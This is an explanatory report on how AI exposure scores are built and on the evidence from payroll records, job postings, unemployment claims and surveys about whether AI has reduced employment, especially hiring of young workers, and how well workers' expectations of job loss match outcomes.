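The 2023 instructions described a chatbot that handled text and code, and treated image tools as extra software. The instructions Mouchel and colleagues wrote in 2026 describe an assistant that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. Many tasks that used to need extra software may now need none. If none of the grants officer's eight E2 tasks needed it, her β would rise from 0.48 to 0.69, even if AI still could not help with the six tasks rated E0. Some of those six will also become exposed as AI improves.

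The task list changes too. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has added, dropped and re-rated tasks since 2023, and that a fixed list can't include new tasks that AI creates for workers. If grants officers start checking AI-written applications, a score from 2023 won't reflect that work.

Asking a newer model to repeat the old ratings does not fully solve the problem. Economists' exposure rose from 10 to just over 50 per cent partly because AI improved and partly because the rater changed, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Yin and colleagues warn that updating scores this way introduces a systematic bias relative to the originals.

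Exposure ratings can be partly checked against observed AI use. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4's ratings match observed use better than those of the three newer models, though this could be because use lags behind capability. But GPT-4's ratings match use poorly among the tasks it rated as at least partly exposed. Mouchel and colleagues' results imply that, for a random pair of these tasks, one with recorded Claude use and one without, GPT-4's rating would be higher for the used task only 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure for Mouchel and colleagues' own ratings was 64 to 67 per cent.

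### Why a perfect score would not be a probability

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score of 0.48 would not mean that the grants officer had a 48 per cent chance of losing her job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A highly exposed occupation may never reach the last stage.

An exposure score describes an occupation, so it doesn't account for differences in AI adoption between employers. A grants officer whose charity bans AI to protect confidential donor data has the same score as one whose charity uses it for everything. SHRM's risk measure comes closer to the individual job because it is based on workers' reports of how much of their own work is automated.

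The price of the AI is only part of the expense of using it. If AI drafts a charity's budget in a minute but an accountant must spend two hours checking it, the charity saves little, and it could lose a grant over a mistake the accountant misses. An employer may therefore reasonably keep a person on a task that AI can do faster.

The effect on jobs also depends on demand for the work. If AI cuts the labour in each grant application by 30 per cent, a charity would have to submit 43 per cent more applications (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep all its officers fully occupied. That might work for one charity, but if every charity does it, they will be competing for the same money.

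Rising demand has helped radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, more than 500 AI imaging products are cleared for use in the United States and there is a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also check scans against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports. An equally exposed occupation without growing demand could have fared much worse.

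AI's effect on a job also depends on how its tasks are linked. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. Suppose an officer at a charity prepares a grant application in five steps, and AI can do all but the third. She must read what AI produced in the first two steps, do the third, and prepare the material for the fourth, which may take her almost as long as doing everything herself. Once AI can do the third step, the charity can give all five to AI. The share of steps that AI can do has risen only from 80 to 100 per cent, but the charity may no longer need her.

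According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an employer can give one task to AI and leave the worker with a narrower job if the links between tasks are weak. Strong links can keep the whole job together, so two occupations with the same average exposure score can have very different prospects. Anthropic cites research by Hampole and colleagues suggesting that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but that concentrating the exposure in a few tasks can offset this effect. A worker who loses two tasks completely can spend more time on the others, which is harder if AI takes over part of every task.

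To turn a score into a probability of job loss, researchers would need data on outcomes over a stated period, such as the share of people in occupations scoring about 0.48 who lose their jobs to AI within two years. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, notes that exposure estimates cannot yet be compared with such data, so nobody knows whether they are correct.

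## What has happened to employment in exposed occupations

Layoffs in AI-exposed occupations as a whole have not clearly risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But American employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties into those occupations, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI. They estimate AI's effect by comparing highly exposed occupations with less exposed ones, or firms that use AI with firms that don't, because no official record gives AI as the reason a job ended or never opened.

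### More and less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT

Hartley and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether, after ChatGPT's release, job postings fell more, or moves out of work rose more, in exposed occupations than in others. Suppose two occupations each had 1,000 job postings a month before the release, and afterwards the more exposed one had 800 and the less exposed one had 850. The 15 per cent fall common to both probably came from something that affected the whole economy, such as higher interest rates. Economists using this method would attribute the remaining relative fall of about 6 per cent (800 ÷ 850 ≈ 0.94) to AI.

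With many occupations and many months, the comparison becomes an equation:

yₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + b(Dₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

- yₒₜ is the outcome, such as job postings, in occupation o and month t.
- αₒ is the occupation's usual level, since some occupations always advertise more than others.
- δₜ is whatever happened to all occupations in that month.
- Dₒ is the occupation's exposure to AI, and Postₜ is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before.
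- b is the extra change after ChatGPT's release for each unit of exposure.
- εₒₜ is everything else.

The paper writes b as β, which is also the name of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score.

Hartley and colleagues used that exposure score to predict each occupation's AI adoption, the share of its workers who use AI at work. They didn't use actual adoption because a struggling employer might push its staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for job cuts that were coming anyway. A difference of ten percentage points in predicted adoption corresponds to a difference of about 0.30 in exposure score, such as the gap between the invented grants officer's 0.48 and an occupation scoring 0.18.

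The job postings data come from Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements, and cover February 2021 to February 2025. The data on moves out of work come from the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of American households, and extend to November 2025.

| Outcome | Exposure score | Change per ten points of predicted adoption | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
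|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Eloundou and colleagues | −2.7% | 2.7 | No |
| Monthly moves into unemployment | Eloundou and colleagues | +0.14 points | 0.12 | No |
| Monthly moves out of the labour force | Eloundou and colleagues | +0.03 points | 0.07 | No |
| Job postings | Anthropic | −11% | 3.9 | Yes |
| Monthly moves into unemployment | Anthropic | +0.24 points | 0.24 | No |
| Monthly moves out of the labour force | Anthropic | −0.01 points | 0.15 | No |

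The standard error indicates how far an estimate might be off by chance, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For the first row, that range runs from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of nearly 3 per cent. The share of workers moving into unemployment each month could have risen by as much as 0.37 percentage points, about a third of the normal rate of 1.1 per cent or so. Sustained for two years, that would mean about nine extra moves into unemployment for every hundred workers. Hartley and colleagues conclude that large-scale displacement has not happened, which seems right, but their results don't rule out an increase of this size.

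The estimates may also miss recent effects because each one averages over the whole period since December 2022, including the first months, when few employers had done much with ChatGPT. According to the same researchers' survey, use of AI at work rose sharply in early 2025, just as the postings data ended.

The 11 per cent fall found using Anthropic's score is harder to interpret. Hartley and colleagues discount it because the score depends largely on observed use of Claude, and employers may use AI most where they already need to cut labour costs. They had used predicted adoption to avoid this problem. Claude's users are also disproportionately programmers, and technology companies hired rapidly in 2021 and 2022 before cutting back, so a fall from that peak could look like an effect of AI.

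However, Anthropic's score may be better at identifying the occupations where AI does the work. If Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings misrate many occupations, the comparison will tend to understate any real effect. According to the paper's conclusion, its findings of no effect also hold with another exposure measure. This is true for moves out of work but not for job postings.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, also used Lightcast data to test whether postings in exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since late 2022. Hiring had slowed overall, but the post found little sign of a separate decline due to AI.

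### Fewer workers in their early twenties

The number of postings doesn't show who gets the jobs. An employer can advertise as many jobs as before but ask for five years' experience. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records, which include workers' ages and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026.

Occupations were sorted into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

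Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Employment at all ages grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent overall.

Employment in an age group can shrink without anyone losing a job. If a firm has eight analysts aged 22 to 25 and two of them turn 26 each year, it must hire two more in that age group each year to keep the number at eight. If it stops hiring, only six will be in the age group after a year, even though all eight still work there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that slower hiring explains the gap. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, and their departure rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the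 least exposed ones.

AI is only one possible cause. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, but controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them hardly changes the result, and neither does excluding computer occupations. Remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners, accounts for only a little of the gap in ADP's data, but other researchers using online profiles and job postings found that it accounted for much more.

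Adjusting for education changes the results most. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, but the gap shrank to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. It isn't clear which figure is better. The adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, but it is needed if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. The 9-point estimate is only weakly statistically significant, and when they adjusted for interest rates and remote work as well, it fell to 8 points and was no longer significant.

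Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. At the start of the pandemic, young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It peaked in mid-2020, returned to its earlier relative level in late 2022, and then fell by about another 17 points. The end of a boom is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the fall should then have stopped at the earlier level, but this doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

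The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Large firms are overrepresented in ADP's sample, so some young people may have found jobs at smaller or newer firms.

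For many knowledge workers, though, the two sources agree. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the national survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows that young people's employment grew faster in exposed occupations than in others. The ADP result is therefore more relevant to an aspiring financial analyst than to an aspiring school administrator.

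Using records of Claude use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to AI completely, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly work on tasks with AI. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved in the decline.

### Are the firms that use AI the ones hiring fewer juniors?

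If AI is causing the decline, the decline should be larger at firms that have adopted AI. An American study found this pattern, but a Danish study did not.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles and job postings from more than 280,000 American firms. In the May 2026 version, they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms at the start of 2023, and the relative decline reached about 9 per cent after six quarters. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend.

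As in ADP's data, the cause was slower hiring. Junior staff at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave. These firms' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, which supports the idea that AI was taking over some of the work.

The decline began surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over, before it could do the work. An employer that expects to need fewer analysts in two years may choose not to hire one now rather than dismiss one later. The decline could prove temporary if employers have overestimated AI. If they have judged it correctly, AI's effect on hiring will look implausibly large when compared with what AI could do at the time, because employers were acting on what they expected it to do later.

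Firms that advertise for AI specialists are larger than average and may differ from others in ways that affect hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior with senior staff in the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit both equally. They also tracked firms before and after their first advertisement for AI specialists. Junior employment did not differ significantly from that at other firms before the advertisement, started falling about two quarters after it, and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. Any other cause of the decline would therefore have to affect juniors more than seniors and begin at about the time each firm adopted AI.

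These firms have about 16 per cent of the employment in the data, so if junior jobs are spread in the same way, a 9 per cent fall at these firms is a loss of about 1.4 per cent of junior jobs overall (0.09 × 0.16). That is far too little to produce ADP's 19 per cent shortfall by itself, even given that ADP's figure covers only exposed occupations and mostly larger firms. Either many other firms have also cut junior hiring because of AI, perhaps without advertising for a specialist, or AI is not the main cause.

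The Danish evidence is less favourable to the AI explanation. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and legal professionals. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

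The researchers compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, and estimated that the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. They could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent, a much tighter limit than Hartley and colleagues achieved. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day. Eighty-five per cent of users said they had spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job.

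Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States. But it had declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage staff to use chatbots as at those that did, and hiring and departures did not differ between the two groups.

This counts against the simplest AI explanation, that firms adopt AI and then need fewer juniors. Employers in general may still be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to replace junior work, whether or not they have adopted it. In that case, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the effect, because both would have cut back.

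The two studies also define adoption differently. An accountancy firm that encourages staff to try ChatGPT may change little about how it works, while one that recruits a specialist to build AI into its operations probably intends to reorganise the work. The Danish records end in 2024, before AI systems could reliably complete long tasks on their own, so they are good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on employment but much weaker evidence about the AI that employers can buy now.

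### Unemployment claims in California

Claims for unemployment insurance are a more direct measure of layoffs. When Californians apply, they choose their previous occupation from a list, so researchers can give each claim an exposure score. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8 per cent in 2017–19 to 30.3 per cent in 2023–25, but the increase was not statistically significant.

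New claims have not surged since then either. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), updated monthly, gives about 49,800 new claims from highly exposed occupations for October 2026. This seasonally adjusted three-month average was 1.3 per cent lower than in September, a normal fluctuation.

The statewide figures hide an increase among graduates. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and sharply in the technology industry.

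AI was probably not the main cause of the 2023 increase. Technology companies were then reversing their rapid pandemic hiring, and the average exposure of Bay Area claimants had started to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. That reversal less easily explains why claims were still high in 2026. Hyman and colleagues see this as a possible early effect of AI, but they have no data on which employers had adopted it.

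These findings suggest that job losses may have risen while hiring slowed, at least for graduates in California. ADP's national data show no increase in departures among exposed young workers, but they exclude firms that closed during the period and might not pick up a rise concentrated in one state. Unemployment claims are a poor guide to young people's employment because many have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and those who have never been hired have no job to claim for. Claims also omit self-employed people and those who quickly find another job.

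### Lower pay in exposed occupations

Employers may also be adjusting pay. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 10th. They found that the difference in exposure lowered wages by 4.9 per cent, with no detectable change in employment. The association was stronger for newly advertised jobs, at 8.7 per cent, and for starting wages, at 10.8 per cent.

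Other researchers have not found this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relationship between exposure and base salaries in ADP's records, including the starting salaries of young workers, and the Danish study found no effect on earnings. ADP's figures leave out bonuses and commissions, which matter a great deal in finance and technology, so they could miss some of the change in pay. If Azar and colleagues are right, an accountant who keeps her job may be worse off in a way layoff counts don't show, because the next job she applies for will pay less than it otherwise would have.

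### Asking workers whether AI cost them a job

A simpler approach is to ask people. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults in July and August 2026, and describes the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6 per cent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

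Three per cent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 2 and 4 per cent. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, a third of the "yes" answers would be errors.

The largest omission is people who had lost a job to AI and not found another, because everyone in Dixon's survey was employed. In the official figures on displaced workers, about two thirds were working again when interviewed. If the same is true of people displaced by AI, then for every two the survey could reach, about one more was unemployed or had left the labour force. Including them would raise the 3 per cent to a little over 4.

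The people missing from the survey probably include those AI has harmed most, such as a translator who has looked for work for a year or a bookkeeper who retired early. The survey also leaves out graduates who have never found a first job.

Workers may not know why they lost their jobs. A programmer whose manager blamed "restructuring" may not know that her team now uses AI to do her work. Another may blame AI after reading about AI layoffs, when he lost his job because his employer lost a contract. The first mistake lowers the number of job losses that workers attribute to AI and the second raises it, and nobody knows which is more common.

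### When employers blame AI for layoffs

Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP, IBM and Block among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs since 2025, and Fortune describes AI as reportedly a leading reason for many layoffs in summer 2026. But an employer's explanation is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts.

One reason is that several explanations for a layoff can be true at once. Suppose a software company hired too many people in 2021, lost customers in 2025, and now uses AI to answer support requests. If it lays off 500 people, it can truthfully mention AI, even if it would have laid off 450 of them anyway. AI would then account for only 50 of the layoffs, and the company may not know that number. It also has a reason to emphasise AI, since investors are likely to prefer a company that is becoming more efficient to one that misjudged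 demand.

AI can also lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work. A company might cut staff to pay for data centres, or because its managers expect AI to replace those staff next year. Such layoffs don't show that AI can do the jobs, and the company may have to hire again if its managers were wrong.

Announcements can understate AI's effect too. An employer that fears bad publicity may describe layoffs caused by AI as a reorganisation. An employer that stops recruiting graduates usually has nothing to announce, so a count of layoffs blamed on AI would miss the slower hiring that appears in both ADP's records and Hosseini and Lichtinger's data.

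Hyman and colleagues tested whether their Californian data could detect layoffs due to AI. They chose six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI and whose explanations seemed plausible from company statements and press coverage. Claims from these employers' former staff jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in highly exposed occupations, and roughly 58 per cent of those affected claimed within ten weeks. This shows that the data would pick up mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but not that AI caused them, because a technology company that cut its programmers for any other reason would produce the same jump.

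## How closely workers' expectations match exposure and actual job loss

Workers in highly exposed occupations estimate a slightly higher chance of losing their jobs to AI than other workers do. It is too early to know whether they are too pessimistic, because the forecasts American workers gave Hartley and colleagues in March 2026 run to March 2028. Older research on job loss from any cause shows that people who expect to lose their jobs are more likely to lose them than people who don't, but they usually overestimate the risk.

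### A five-point difference

Hartley and colleagues split workers into two groups by occupation, using exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. On average, the more exposed group put their chance of losing their jobs to AI within two years at 21 per cent, and the less exposed group put it at 16 per cent. The scores come from lists of tasks, so workers' opinions of their own jobs can't have affected them. This makes the gap reasonable evidence that expectations partly follow what AI can do. However, the two averages fit the overall mean of 20 per cent only if about four fifths of workers are in the more exposed group, so small differences between them shouldn't carry much weight.

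The five-point gap is also small compared with the differences among individual workers. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, analysed a survey that asked older Americans for the percentage chance that they would lose their jobs for any reason. The standard deviation of their answers, or their typical distance from the mean, was about 25 points. If answers about AI vary as much and the two exposure groups are the same size, each group's average is 2.5 points from the overall average, and exposure accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in answers ((2.5 ÷ 25)² = 0.01). The rest is variation among workers in the same group. A finer measure of exposure than "more" or "less" would explain more, but probably not much more.

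Whether people use AI at work explains slightly more of the variation than their exposure does. Users averaged 7 points higher than non-users. If a third of workers are users, that difference accounts for just under 2 per cent of the variation, calculated by the same method.

Exposure also only partly predicts British workers' expectations. Green, Grant and colleagues (*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, 2025) found in a representative survey that 24 per cent of workers expected to lose out from AI in their working lives and 10 per cent expected to gain. These expectations were correlated with experts' exposure scores, but they also varied with education, gender, age and employment sector. Green and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot explain who expects to gain and who expects to lose.

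That is unsurprising, since most exposure scores don't distinguish between tasks AI helps a worker do and tasks it does in her place. Two equally exposed translators could reasonably hold opposite views if one sells cheap, routine translations and the other can now take on twice as many well-paid clients. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, even reports that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to improve their earnings and employment prospects. This is compatible with the American result, because a programmer can put her chance of losing her job at 21 per cent and still expect to earn more if she keeps it.

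The effect of education is clearest in an April 2026 British survey by Opinium for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of workers with degrees worried that AI would replace them in their own jobs, compared with 34 per cent of those without. Graduates tend to do work that is more exposed to AI, so exposure may explain part of this gap.

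Knowledge workers who use AI more are not always more afraid of it. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, 67 per cent of lawyers used AI at work, compared with 56 per cent of programmers, but the lawyers who used it put their risk, on average, at less than half the programmers' figure. Those averages come from about 46 lawyers and 127 programmers, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gap. Cashiers who used AI gave a higher average than programmers, at 34 per cent, but there were only about five of them.

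Careless answers probably account for some of the variation in workers' expectations that exposure doesn't explain. But even workers who judged their risk perfectly would often disagree with an exposure score, because they also know how their employer is doing.

### Why SHRM finds a stronger match

SHRM reports that its measure of displacement risk is "strongly correlated" with workers' expectations across the 46 occupations it studied, though it doesn't say how strongly. This result and the figure of 1 or 2 per cent can both hold, because SHRM compared occupations and the smaller figure concerns individuals. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people in the same occupation. Hartley and colleagues' two groups are an extreme case. The group with higher exposure also has higher average fear, so the correlation between the two pairs of averages is perfect, and would be even if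 average fear were 16.1 per cent in one group and 16 per cent in the other.

SHRM also took both measures from the same survey. Its estimate that about 40 per cent of software developers' jobs are at least half automated relies on workers' descriptions of their own tasks. A developer who overestimates how much of her work AI does will probably also overestimate her chance of losing her job. Such mistakes would strengthen the correlation without making anyone's forecast more accurate. SHRM leaves open whether workers' concerns reflect their actual risk.

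Hartley and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on this point because their exposure scores and survey answers came from different people. It suggests that workers' expectations can help identify the occupations most at risk, but that occupation poorly predicts what an individual worker expects.

### Forecasts to 2028, data to 2025

In their July 2026 draft, Hartley and colleagues say that workers' fears "are not borne out" because job postings up to February 2025 and moves out of work up to November 2025 showed no significant response to AI. But they first asked all workers about their risk over the next two years in March 2026, four months after the later series ends, so none of the measured outcomes fall within the period those workers were judging. People who used AI at work were asked earlier, from about March 2025, but even their first forecasts run until about March 2027, after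 both series end.

The data show that AI had not caused large-scale displacement by late 2025. That is a reason to doubt that it will by 2028, but not a strong one if AI keeps improving quickly. A programmer may know that nobody on her team has lost a job to AI and still think she has a 20 per cent chance of losing hers.

Hartley described the result more cautiously in September 2026, saying that substantial disruption of the labour market as a whole "is not yet visible" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *More optimistic results on AI and job markets*, 2026). The draft concludes that the data cannot show whether workers are correctly forecasting future displacement or misreading their own experience of AI.

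If workers' 20 per cent estimate is right on average and the risk is spread evenly over the two years, AI should have displaced about 6 in every 100 workers by October 2026, seven months into the period (1 − 0.8^(7/24) ≈ 0.06). Displacement on that scale should be visible in unemployment claims, but California Policy Lab's tracker shows no surge in claims from highly exposed occupations up to that month. This is evidence against steady job losses at the rate workers expected, at least in California. Workers could still be right if most of the losses come in 2027 and early 2028.

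### How much job loss is normal?

Hartley and colleagues also compare the 20 per cent with job loss from all causes, which they describe differently in different parts of the draft. Figures marked "about" in the table are conversions that assume the same risk in both years.

| Part of the draft | What it describes | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Job loss that workers expect | 16–18% | about 29–33% |
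| Survey results | Job loss that workers expected in 2024 | 13% | about 24% |
| Survey results | Actual job loss, from a government household survey | 16% | about 29% |
| Conclusion | Actual job loss, from the same government survey | about 10–11% | slightly under 20% |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile because they describe the same data differently. Both could be correct if the same people lose jobs repeatedly. If 16 of every 100 workers lose a job in the first year, the two-year figure stays below 20 only if fewer than 4 of the other 84 lose one in the second year, a rate of under 5 per cent.

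Some fall in the rate is plausible, because people who have just started a job are more likely to lose it. In Hendren's data, nearly 6 per cent of workers with less than five years in their jobs lost them within a year, compared with under 2 per cent of those who had been there longer. Still, a fall from 16 to 5 per cent would be very large, and the draft does not give the two-year rate its conclusion depends on.

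The definition of job loss matters even more. Hendren counted only involuntary job losses, excluding resignations and retirements, and found a rate of 3.1 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent over two years. His sample averaged 56 years old, but he found a similar rate, 2.8 per cent, in a survey of household heads who averaged 41. A benchmark of 16 per cent a year probably includes many other kinds of separation, such as the end of a temporary contract.

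Workers' forecast of 20 per cent is therefore about two thirds of the normal two-year rate of job loss on one benchmark and more than three times the normal rate on another. Whether their fears look exaggerated or reasonable by comparison depends on which benchmark is used. Neither benchmark can show whether the forecasts are right, because workers were judging a cause of job loss that barely existed when most of the benchmark data were collected.

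### What the null result leaves possible

Even for the period they cover, Hartley and colleagues' results do not rule out a meaningful increase in job loss. Normally, about 1.1 per cent of workers move into unemployment each month. That share could have risen by as much as 0.37 percentage points for every ten points of predicted AI adoption.

Monthly changes this small are hard to picture, but they can be converted into a risk over two years. If a worker has the same chance *m* of becoming unemployed every month, her chance of avoiding it for 24 months in a row is (1 − *m*)²⁴, so:

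two-year risk = 1 − (1 − *m*)²⁴

| Effect of ten more points of predicted adoption | Monthly risk | Two-year risk | Difference from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.10% | 23% | 0 |
| Lower limit | 1.00% | 21% | −2 points |
| Best estimate | 1.24% | 26% | +3 points |
| Upper limit | 1.47% | 30% | +7 points |

At the upper limit, about seven more workers in every hundred, or about 20 in an office of 300, would become unemployed at least once in two years. The true two-year figures are probably lower than those in the table, because some workers become unemployed repeatedly while others have very secure jobs.

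The upper limit is also larger than the gap in perceived risk that Hartley and colleagues found, with exposed workers putting their risk only 5 points higher than less exposed workers did. If the two groups differ by about ten points in predicted adoption, the results can't rule out that exposed workers judged their extra risk correctly.

The results are even less useful for judging the 16 per cent that the less exposed workers expected, because a difference-in-differences comparison would miss any rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in every occupation.

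The overall unemployment data are more useful for testing the full 20 per cent. If AI displaced a fifth of workers over two years, on top of normal job loss, and all of them became unemployed, the monthly share moving into unemployment would rise from 1.1 to about 2 per cent. No rise close to that size had happened by November 2025. The rise could be smaller if many displaced workers went straight into new jobs or retired, or if AI mostly took jobs that people would have lost anyway.

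### Workers can partly foresee losing their jobs

Hendren's study tests whether hardly anyone sells private unemployment insurance because workers know more about their own jobs than an insurer could. Industry consultants suggested this explanation for why PayCheck Guardian, an American company that began selling such insurance in 2008, stopped the next year. The study uses surveys in which people estimated their percentage chance of losing their jobs and were interviewed again later to find out whether they had.

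Workers did know something about their own risk that an insurer would struggle to find out. Hendren compared people with similar occupations, industries, pay and time in the job, and found that those who reported a higher chance of losing their job were more likely to lose it within a year. The pattern held when he compared the same person's answers in different years, so it isn't just that anxious people tend to hold insecure jobs. Some households also acted on their expectations. When workers put the chance of job loss above 50 per cent, their spouses were about 2 percentage points more likely to start work than when workers put it at zero. The normal rate is about 4 per cent.

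In several other studies, workers' expectations also helped to predict job loss. Stephens's *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (2004) found that stated expectations were significant predictors of later job loss. Campbell, Carruth and colleagues (2001) found that British workers' fear of unemployment in 1996 and 1997 helped to predict who became unemployed. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, found that Australians can foresee losing their jobs at least to some extent.

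Yet workers' estimates were much too high on average. The table combines Hendren's figures with those of Dickerson and Green.

| Workers | Period judged | Average stated chance of job loss | Share who lost their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1999–2005 | Two years | 21.4% | 9.7% |
| Australia, 2001–07 | One year | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| Older Americans, 1992–2013 | One year | 15.7% | 3.1% |

Workers' answers also overstated the differences in their risk. In Hendren's data, each extra percentage point in a worker's stated chance of losing their job was associated with only a 0.08-point rise in actual job loss, so someone who answered 50 was about 4 points more likely to lose their job than someone who answered 0. Only about 2 per cent of those who answered 0 lost their jobs, so the more worried worker's risk was still roughly three times as high.

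Among Germans who put the chance of losing their jobs at 100 per cent, only 42 per cent lost them within two years. Of those who put it at zero, 5.9 per cent lost theirs, so this group underestimated its risk even though workers as a whole overestimated theirs.

Delayed job losses, which Dickerson and Green considered as an explanation, do not account for the gap between expected and actual job loss. Only another 1.9 per cent of Australians lost their jobs in the year after the one they had been asked about, and those who had reported a high chance of job loss were no more likely to be among them. Few people avoided losing their jobs by resigning first, since workers who expected job loss were only slightly more likely to quit.

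A better explanation is that mistakes about rare events are mostly overestimates. A worker whose true risk is 3 per cent can overstate it by up to 97 percentage points but understate it by only 3. Some respondents also misunderstood the questions. In about 5 per cent of the Australian answers, the chances of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100 per cent, although only one can happen first.

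Workers were too optimistic, however, about what would happen after they lost their jobs. Among Germans who lost their jobs after saying it would be easy to find another as good, fewer than half had a job paying at least 90 per cent as much the following year. A knowledge worker who overestimates her chance of losing her job may still underestimate how much losing it would cost her.

### Why past forecasts may be a poor guide to AI

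We can't use this record to correct workers' forecasts about AI, because the size of the error depends on the true risk, which nobody knows for AI. Germans overestimated their two-year risk by a factor of about two, but that doesn't justify cutting the 20 per cent that Americans expect from AI to 10 per cent.

Suppose one respondent in five picks a number at random, averaging 50, while the others know their risk exactly. If the true risk is 3 per cent, the average answer will be 12.4 per cent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 3), about four times the true risk. If the true risk is 30 per cent, the average answer will be 34 per cent, nearly right. Because random answers exaggerate the risk much less when job loss is common, halving workers' estimates would make them less accurate if AI turned out to be a serious threat to jobs.

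Workers may also know less about AI than about other causes of job loss. Hendren estimated that workers learn about 80 per cent of what they will know about a coming job loss in the year before it happens, and only about 10 per cent in the year before that. This makes sense if they mostly learn from events such as a lost contract or a new manager. An accountant may hear in March that her office will close in September, but she has no inside knowledge of what AI will be able to do in two years, so her forecast for the second year is likely to be mostly guesswork.

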